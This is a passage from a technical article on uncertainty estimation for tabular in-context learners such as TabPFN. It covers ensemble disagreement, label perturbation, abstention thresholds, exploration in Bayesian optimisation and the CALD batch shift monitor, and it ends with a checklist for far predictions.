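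This supports the general idea, but the trial differs from the proposed test in two ways. It repeats the query exactly, which encourages copying, and its epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that a larger model would resolve, rather than the uncertainty that more examples in the context would resolve.

### Comparing separately pretrained networks

Another check is to pretrain several PFNs with different starting weights and different synthetic data, then measure how much their predictions differ. *On the Uncertainty in Prior-Data Fitted Network Pretraining*, a 2026 ICML abstract, reports that larger models and more pretraining do not remove all the uncertainty in PFN predictions.

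Hülskamp and colleagues measure disagreement between networks as the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If two networks predict 0.9 and 0.1, the average prediction is 0.5, and the disagreement is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats.

Disagreement among pretrained networks measures uncertainty about the outcome of pretraining, and it misses any error the networks share. In the two-region case, networks that had all learned exact Bayesian prediction would output 0.5, so their disagreement would be zero even though 0.193 nats of epistemic uncertainty remain. Disagreement would also be zero if the networks had all learned the same unjustified default.

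Fortini and colleagues object that methods based on a network's weights describe uncertainty about the trained model rather than about the task. Hülskamp and colleagues reply that these are separate levels of uncertainty, and that methods that keep the network fixed cannot detect variation between networks. The coin case supports both sides because neither measurement can replace the other.

Disagreement is higher on unfamiliar datasets. Among eight full-size TabICLv2 networks, median disagreement was 0.0011 nats on 30 datasets within the range of the prior and 0.0043 nats on 38 datasets that were outside that range or whose test rows came from different groups or later periods. The median share of rows on which two networks chose different classes rose from 1.0 to 2.2 per cent, but the evidence for that increase is weaker (p = 0.06).

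Those datasets don't isolate the effect of distance. In a more controlled test, Hülskamp and colleagues multiplied the features of their synthetic test tables by 1.5, 2 or 3 and compared one network at a time with a close approximation of the exact Bayesian answer. With 64 or more context rows, the network's predictions became worse relative to that answer as the factor increased. However, the scaling makes the whole table unlike the pretraining data, so it doesn't test queries that are far from their own context. A useful extension would move only the queries and record both the error and the disagreement between networks. This would take a lot of compute, since each full-size network took about 173 GPU-hours to pretrain.

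Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, argue that ensembles can show when their existing hypotheses conflict, but not when a hypothesis is missing. Part of their argument is that the disagreement among M equally weighted networks cannot exceed ln M. For five networks this limit is 1.609 nats, which has no effect on two-class predictions because their entropy never exceeds 0.693 nats.

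Their experiment is more relevant. They trained five image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mix of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. The unfamiliar SVHN images tended to have higher total entropy, but their epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher than that of the CIFAR-10 images.

Aldomà and colleagues propose a separate model of how likely each input is. In the two-region case, such a model would flag the query because no context row lies in B. But it would also flag the query if B's coin were known to be fair, because it detects unfamiliar inputs rather than uncertainty about their labels.

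### Perturbing the labels in the context

*TabCUQ* keeps the network fixed and studies what it calls context uncertainty, which combines a prediction's bias with its variation across fresh contexts.

Variation between contexts can be large enough to change a conclusion. In one example, TabPFN 2.6 estimated the effect of a mutation on a protein's stability 20 times, each time from a random context of 100 rows. Six estimates were positive and 14 were negative.

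To measure both parts, the method adds random noise to the context's labels, leaves the features unchanged, and reruns the model many times. The standard deviation of the new predictions estimates the variation. The largest shift from the original prediction serves as an allowance for bias. The 95% interval is then

original prediction ± (1.96 × standard deviation + largest shift)

Like predictive updates, the method fails to detect the lack of knowledge about B in the two-region case. For an exact Bayesian predictor, noise in A's labels doesn't affect the prediction in B, so the standard deviation and the largest shift are both zero, and the interval shrinks to the single value 0.5. The zero variation is correct, because a fresh context from A would also give 0.5, but the zero bias allowance is wrong, because the true probability in B differs from 0.5 by 0.25 on average. The good coverage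 that *TabCUQ* reports in its experiments therefore may not hold for queries in regions without context rows.

### Label noise that raises epistemic estimates

Noise and ignorance can also rise together. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (Qchohi and Rossi, 2026) trains a small transformer on modular arithmetic. Each task has two hidden numbers, a and b, and the label z is the remainder when ax + by is divided by a fixed number p. The model receives examples of x, y and z and predicts z for a new x and y.

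To split the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, they sampled several versions of the network's weights from an approximate posterior and measured how much the resulting predictions disagreed. They used two approximations, IVON and Laplace. When they replaced a growing share of the context's labels with random numbers, both estimates rose. The epistemic estimate rose more with Laplace.

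This does not necessarily mean that the split failed, because unreliable labels also make the rule harder to identify. Suppose two rules are equally likely, and one always labels the query "yes" while the other always labels it "no". A reliable example that identifies the rule leaves no epistemic uncertainty. If the example's label is right only 75 per cent of the time, the rules have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 afterwards, and 0.562 nats of epistemic uncertainty remain. The experiment does show, however, that a high epistemic estimate cannot be taken as a sign that the labels are clean.

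Their results for context size are more troubling. As the number of examples grew from 1 to 32, accuracy improved steadily, but epistemic uncertainty first rose and then fell sharply. It was below its peak when the model had the fewest examples and was least accurate, possibly because the sampled networks agreed on a spread-out prediction, which the split counts as noise rather than epistemic uncertainty. A shared default prediction for queries far from the data would also keep epistemic uncertainty low.

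### Conflict is not the same as ignorance

As the three coins showed, modest epistemic uncertainty doesn't imply much knowledge, even when it is calculated exactly. In region B it is 28 per cent of total uncertainty, so a user who treated anything below 30 per cent as a sign of knowledge would accept a prediction made without any knowledge.

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) argues that mutual information reflects conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. It objects that mutual information isn't highest when every bias is equally likely, and that it can change when a belief shifts without becoming wider or narrower. If the bias is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, the mutual information is 0.027 nats. Moving that range to 0.45–0.85 raises it to 0.030 nats, although the range is no wider and the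 total uncertainty falls.

Mutual information is still useful despite the critique, since it measures how much one label would reveal on average. But it can be low even when there is a great deal left to learn from many labels.

Wimmer and colleagues also question the aleatoric part. It averages over the predictor's beliefs, so the true noise can be higher or lower. In region B the aleatoric part is 0.5 nats, but the true noise is 0.693 nats if the coin is fair and 0 if it always lands the same way. The variational method gives 0.637 nats from one hypothetical label. This is an upper bound on the Bayesian estimate of 0.5, but the true noise could still be higher.

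Their experiments show how much the choice of method can matter. They trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. Both an ensemble of ten networks and a Laplace approximation gave higher uncertainty estimates for the polygons. With Laplace, almost all the increase was epistemic, whereas the ensemble's aleatoric estimate rose as well.

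## Deciding whether to trust, refuse or explore a far prediction

No matter how an estimator divides the uncertainty, someone who gets a prediction of 0.5 for a pump at 140 °C has to decide what to do with it. They can act on it, refuse to, or run a pump at that temperature and see what happens. Anyone who uses the model on a stream of queries also needs to notice when the queries start to come from a new part of the input space.

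### Refusing to answer

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 4, and abstaining earns 0. If the most probable class has probability p, answering earns on average

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

which is positive only when p is above 0.8. If a wrong answer costs c times what a correct one earns, the threshold is c/(1 + c), so a mistake that costs 19 times as much calls for a probability above 0.95.

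The table applies the 0.8 threshold to possible predictions for a far query. The last column assumes that the two labels are actually equally likely in that region.

| Far prediction | Expected reward at face value | Decision | Actual average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | −1.5 | abstain | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1, the context frequencies | 0.5 | answer | −1.5 |
| 0.98 / 0.02, a continued trend | 0.9 | answer | −1.5 |

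With these rewards, a fallback to equal probabilities is safe because it always leads to abstention. A fallback to the context frequencies is unsafe because it can lead to action without any evidence about the particular pump. If 90 of 100 pumps in the log survived the month, a model that ignores the features gives every far pump a 0.9 chance of surviving, which is above the threshold. Acting on that base rate is sometimes right, for instance if temperature has no effect on failure, but the base rate is in doubt for a pump far outside the log.

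For a single decision like this, the split between noise and ignorance doesn't matter if the probabilities are right. All three coins from the start have a 0.5 chance of heads, so none of them passes the threshold for a prediction. The split matters afterwards, when the user decides whether more data would help. Low epistemic uncertainty doesn't by itself justify answering, since it need not reflect knowledge.

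Kang and colleagues tested selective classification, in which a model may abstain, with the same rewards on four image datasets. One network predicted the reward for every action, including abstaining, and chose the action with the highest predicted reward. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to these values on unfamiliar images will abstain. They compared this network with an ordinary classifier, for which abstaining was never the right answer in training.

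The reward network and the classifier earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward network abstained more often and increasingly outperformed the classifier, which almost never abstained. The reward network's rewards also came fairly close to an upper limit that Kang and colleagues obtained by recalibrating a classifier on the unfamiliar images and then applying the best threshold.

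This is good evidence for the value of a cautious default, but weaker evidence for predicting rewards. A threshold of 0.8 can also be applied to an ordinary classifier's probabilities, but Kang and colleagues tried a threshold only after that recalibration, which users can't do in practice because they have no labels for the unfamiliar images. The default was also cautious only because no class was common enough to be worth guessing. With a 90/10 split, the best constant prediction of the reward for naming the majority class is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. This is higher than the reward for abstaining, so a network that reverted to this prediction would name the majority class for every unfamiliar query. The experiments also used ordinary networks rather than in-context learners.

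### Separating far queries from overlapping classes

Many systems refuse predictions with high entropy. For two classes, refusing when entropy is above 0.5 nats is the same as refusing when the top probability is below 0.8. With more classes, the two rules can disagree. A prediction of 0.8 with the rest spread evenly over three other classes has an entropy of 0.72 nats, while 0.75 against 0.25 has only 0.56. An entropy threshold would accept the second prediction more readily, even though its top probability is below the 0.8 needed to justify an answer. The top probability is therefore better suited to a threshold set by weighing wrong answers against refusals.

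Neither quantity shows why a prediction is uncertain. Refusing to predict is reasonable both for a pump at 55 °C, which falls between the pumps that failed and those that survived, and for one at 140 °C. At 55 °C, a new kind of measurement, such as pressure, may help more than extra rows of the same kind. At 140 °C, it is necessary to add records of hot pumps to the log.

The query's distance to the nearest context row, in standardised units, helps to separate these cases. One possible cut-off is the 99th percentile of the distances from each context row to its nearest neighbour. With this cut-off, about one ordinary query in a hundred will count as far.

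| Query | Top probability above 0.8 | Top probability 0.8 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Near the context | answer | refuse, since the classes probably overlap |
| Far from the context | hold back, since the confidence may come from the context frequencies or a trend | refuse, and label examples nearby if the case matters |

Distance is a crude test of whether to trust a prediction. An irrelevant column can make a query look far from the data, and TabPFN-v2 forecast seasonal patterns well even though the time index was always out of range. With many columns, a query can also look close despite an extreme value in one of them. For 100 independent, normally distributed columns, two typical rows are about 14 standard deviations apart, and moving one column 10 standard deviations from the mean raises that only to about 17. It therefore makes sense to check each column's range as well as the overall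 distance.

One can also test extrapolation directly by removing the hottest tenth of the pumps from the context, predicting their outcomes from the remaining rows, and adding up the rewards. A clearly positive total is a reason to trust predictions for pumps somewhat hotter than any in the log, but not a prediction at 140 °C if the hottest pump in the log was at 63 °C.

### Choosing where to experiment

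An experimenter may want to investigate far queries instead of avoiding them. In Bayesian optimisation, a model predicts the results of untried experiments, and a score determines which to run next. One common score, the upper confidence bound, is the predicted mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. It favours settings that look good and settings about which little is known.

Suppose every experiment either succeeds or fails, and the goal is to find the setting with the highest success rate. A setting near the existing data has a mean of 0.95 and an epistemic standard deviation of 0.05. A far setting has a mean of 0.5. The score is the mean plus two standard deviations.

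| Standard deviation used | Far setting | Near setting | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total (0.5 far, 0.218 near) | 1.50 | 1.39 | far |
| Epistemic, close to zero at the far setting (0.02) | 0.54 | 1.05 | near |
| Epistemic, every far success rate equally likely (0.289) | 1.08 | 1.05 | far |

The total standard deviation of a yes/no outcome is √(p(1 − p)), which depends only on the predicted probability p. The far setting would therefore keep its score of 1.50 even after a thousand trials had shown that it succeeds half the time. Total variance caused the same problem in the five-button test. Fortini and colleagues similarly object that existing optimisation methods for TabPFN use its total variance, and so run too many experiments where results are merely noisy.

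If the score uses the epistemic standard deviation, the choice depends on which interpretation of the far uncertainty is right. With a value of 0.02, the search stays near the data, but with 0.289 the far setting scores slightly higher and the search moves there. If the score added 1.5 standard deviations instead of 2, the near setting would score higher even with 0.289, at 1.025 compared with 0.933.

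Fortini and colleagues see it as an advantage that their method gives low epistemic variance far from the moons and spirals. Standard upper-confidence-bound scores can recommend extreme candidates, which is a problem when the best answer should stay close to known cases, as in their example of a search for molecules that must remain stable or non-toxic. A score based on their epistemic variance should be less likely to recommend such candidates.

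They did not run an optimisation to test this. If distant candidates are dangerous, explicitly limiting the search's distance from the data is a simpler way to get the same protection. Low epistemic readings are a less dependable safeguard, because the same method gave its highest readings outside the data's range in the one-feature logistic test.

Staying near the data can also mean missing a better setting, and how much that matters depends on how good the near setting is. Suppose the near setting succeeds 95 per cent of the time and every success rate is equally likely at the far setting. The far setting then has a 5 per cent chance of being better. Knowing its success rate, and switching if it is better, would add an average of only 0.00125 successes per experiment. The first trial at the far setting is expected to yield 0.45 fewer successes than a trial at the near one, so it would take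 at least 360 later experiments to recover the loss.

If the best near setting succeeds only 60 per cent of the time, exploring looks much more attractive. The far setting now has a 40 per cent chance of being better, the average gain is 0.08 successes per experiment, and the first trial gives up only 0.1. But if the far setting's epistemic reading is 0.02 and the near setting's epistemic standard deviation is still 0.05, the near setting still scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.54. The search would miss a potentially large improvement because of a reading that may only reflect the lack of nearby rows.

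*Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* reports a case in which too little exploration may have hurt a search. It tested TabPFN-v2 in a search method for five minimisation problems with 1,000 variables each, in place of a radial basis function network, a simple model that predicts from distances to known points. TabPFN had lower errors than the network in all ten accuracy tests, but the search ended with worse solutions on all five problems.

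Predictions on one of the problems suggest why. As candidates moved away from the data, TabPFN's predictions stayed between 12 and 15 (in units of 10¹⁸), close to the mean training label of 14, while the other model's fell from 0.2 to −66. Since the search chose the candidates with the lowest predictions, the other model's extreme values would have led it into unexplored regions, and TabPFN's predictions would not have.

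That search used only predicted means. In another comparison, with 10 to 100 variables, the selection rule also used uncertainty, and TabPFN did significantly better than a Gaussian process in 71 of 87 cases and worse in 2. This doesn't show that total variance works in general, because the test functions have no noise, so all of the uncertainty about them is ignorance and there is no noise to separate from it. The paper also attributes the gains mainly to more accurate predictions.

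### Monitoring batches of queries

A monitor judges a whole batch of queries at once. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, introduce one for PFNs called CALD, short for Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement. It needs no labels for the new batch, but it does need access to the network's weights, because it temporarily retrains the last layers. The predictions that users receive still come from the original network. With the settings from the main experiments, the steps are:

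1. Set aside 128 labelled rows from the same source as the context. These are the anchor rows.
2. Take 128 other queries from that source and record the class that the model predicts for each.
3. Retrain the last layers for 50 steps with two goals: predict the anchor rows' true labels, and give low probability to the classes recorded in step 2.
4. Record the log loss on the anchor rows, then restore the original weights.
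5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on 50 ordinary batches to find the usual range of this loss.
6. Do the same with the new batch, and raise an alarm if its anchor loss is below the 5th percentile of the usual values.

A low anchor loss triggers the alarm because the loss stays high on ordinary batches. The queries in an ordinary batch resemble the anchor rows, so pushing the network away from its mostly correct predictions for the batch also damages its predictions for the anchor rows. If the batch is unlike the anchor rows and the network's predictions for it are uncertain, the push does less damage and the anchor loss can fall.

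The model's lack of confidence weakens the retraining gradient. With two classes, retraining lowers the loss −ln(1 − q), where q is the model's probability for the recorded class. The slope of this loss with respect to the log-odds is q, so the gradient is about half as large for a query predicted at 0.5 as for one predicted at 0.95.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the anchor loss is lower on average for sufficiently extreme shifts. The proof requires a condition that did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they estimated it. But when they measured the conflict between the two goals directly, they found less of it on shifted batches in nine of the ten datasets, so the mechanism has reasonable empirical support even where the theorem doesn't apply.

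For batches from the usual source, the chance of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen percentile and K is the number of ordinary batches. With α = 0.05 and K = 50, that is 7.0 per cent. This bound holds only if all settings are fixed in advance. It doesn't cover the main results, because Nguyen and colleagues chose a learning rate for each dataset using batches they knew to be shifted. They report that a single fixed rate detects shifts about as well on average, with false alarms close to the bound. The bound also doesn't limit alarms for shifts that leave accuracy intact.

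### How well the monitor works

Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 scores that need no retraining, using TabPFN 2.5 and version 2 of TabICL on 14 datasets. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which happened on seven datasets. A good monitor raises an alarm for all seven and no others. The table shows average results for CALD and five of the other scores, with harmful shifts averaged separately from the rest.

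| Score | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Top class probability (softmax confidence) | 95% | 45% |
| Entropy | 96% | 42% |
| GradOrth | 76% | 64% |
| Distance to nearest context rows | 86% | 14% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 13% |

GradOrth and Mahalanobis distance both use the network's internal features, not the raw columns. GradOrth measures how closely a query's features follow the main directions of ordinary features. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the query's features are from the nearest class centre, adjusted for the spread of the data.

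Nguyen and colleagues conclude that CALD has the best trade-off between the two goals. These averages make that plausible with TabICL but not with TabPFN, where the top class probability detected more of the harmful shifts than CALD and raised about as few alarms on the harmless ones. CALD with TabPFN did especially badly on tissue images from a new hospital, raising an alarm for only 19 per cent of batches although accuracy had fallen by 8.9 points.

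Some of CALD's success in avoiding alarms on harmless shifts is also weaker evidence for the method than it appears. Its four best results on these shifts were for Adult Income with both models, Folktables with TabPFN and CelebA with TabICL. In all four, the shifted batches usually had higher anchor losses than ordinary ones, the reverse of what the method predicts. On Adult Income, every shifted batch had a higher loss than every ordinary one. The test raised no alarm because it ignores high losses, not because it had identified the shift as harmless.

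The distance scores almost always flagged harmless shifts. The distance check for single queries could also raise false alarms, since a query can be far from the context and still get a correct prediction.

The most extreme case was Covertype, where the task is to identify one of seven forest types. The context came from elevations of 2,000 to 2,500 metres and the queries from above 3,000. TabPFN's accuracy fell from 90.4 to 6.9 per cent, below the 14.3 per cent expected from random guessing. Nguyen and colleagues describe its predictions as near-uniform, although the mean entropy was 1.48 nats, noticeably below the maximum of 1.95.

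Simple methods would have helped here. The top class probability and CALD both flagged every batch. Refusing each query with a top class probability below 0.8 would have excluded at least 57 per cent of queries, because the mean entropy was too high for more than 43 per cent of predictions to reach that threshold.

### When the model is confidently wrong

The benchmark hardly tests the case where a model stays confident while wrong. On every harmful shift, an alarm based on the top class probability went off for at least 74 per cent of batches, which suggests that the model's confidence had fallen on each shift. If confidence stayed high, wrong answers would pass both the 0.8 threshold and an entropy threshold.

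CALD would then lose the weaker push that comes from uncertain predictions. It could still work if the new queries had different internal features, so that retraining on them changed the last layers in a way that conflicted less with the anchor rows. On one dataset of hospital admissions, CALD raised an alarm for 92 per cent of batches even though TabPFN had become slightly more confident on the shifted rows. Accuracy had also risen, from 88.6 to 90.9 per cent, so CALD had detected a change in the queries that didn't need an alarm. CALD would probably raise no alarm for a batch of confident but wrong predictions if the batch had features like those of the anchor rows.

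Nguyen and colleagues explain why some errors of this kind are unavoidable. A shift lowers accuracy only if it moves queries towards inputs that the model gets wrong, but CALD responds to shifts anywhere in the input distribution. In a synthetic test, they moved the inputs along the boundary between the classes, which does not lower accuracy. A move of 0.7 standard deviations had little effect, but moves of 2.1 and 7.1 triggered alarms.

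They also list failures that CALD isn't designed to catch, including changes in the rule that links inputs to labels, changes in class shares alone, new classes, adversarial inputs and engineering errors such as mismatched columns. CALD may also miss a single far query because it judges batches. One pump at 140 °C among 127 ordinary ones may have little effect on the anchor loss. In a test on bird photographs, detection started at chance and improved as the share of unusual photographs in the batch grew.

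Pretraining a model to handle shifts has not removed the need for such checks. Drift-Resilient TabPFN was pretrained on synthetic tasks whose rules change over time. On the harmful shifts, it was on average 2.2 points less accurate than standard TabPFN, although it was 3.8 points more accurate on Covertype.

### A checklist for far predictions

1. Calculate the probability threshold from the costs of right and wrong answers. A top probability below it justifies refusing, whatever the cause of the uncertainty. A higher one justifies going on to step 2.
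2. Measure the query's distance from the context, overall and in each column. If the query is near, good accuracy on held-out rows justifies acting on the prediction. If it is far, that accuracy says little about it.
3. For a confident far prediction, compare it with the context frequencies and test the model on held-out rows from the edge of the data. A match with the frequencies justifies treating the prediction as no more than a base rate. Good results at the edge justify acting only at similar distances in the same direction.
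4. If the case matters, add made-up labelled examples beside the query. A prediction that moves substantially justifies collecting real labels there. One that doesn't move does not justify calling the outcome random.
5. Before experimenting far from the data, decide which settings are safe and build that limit into the search. A low epistemic reading alone doesn't justify ruling out a distant setting, and a high total variance alone doesn't justify trying it.
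6. For a stream of queries, monitor batches as well. An alarm justifies labelling a sample of the batch to measure accuracy. Silence justifies continuing with the checks on single queries, but not dropping them.
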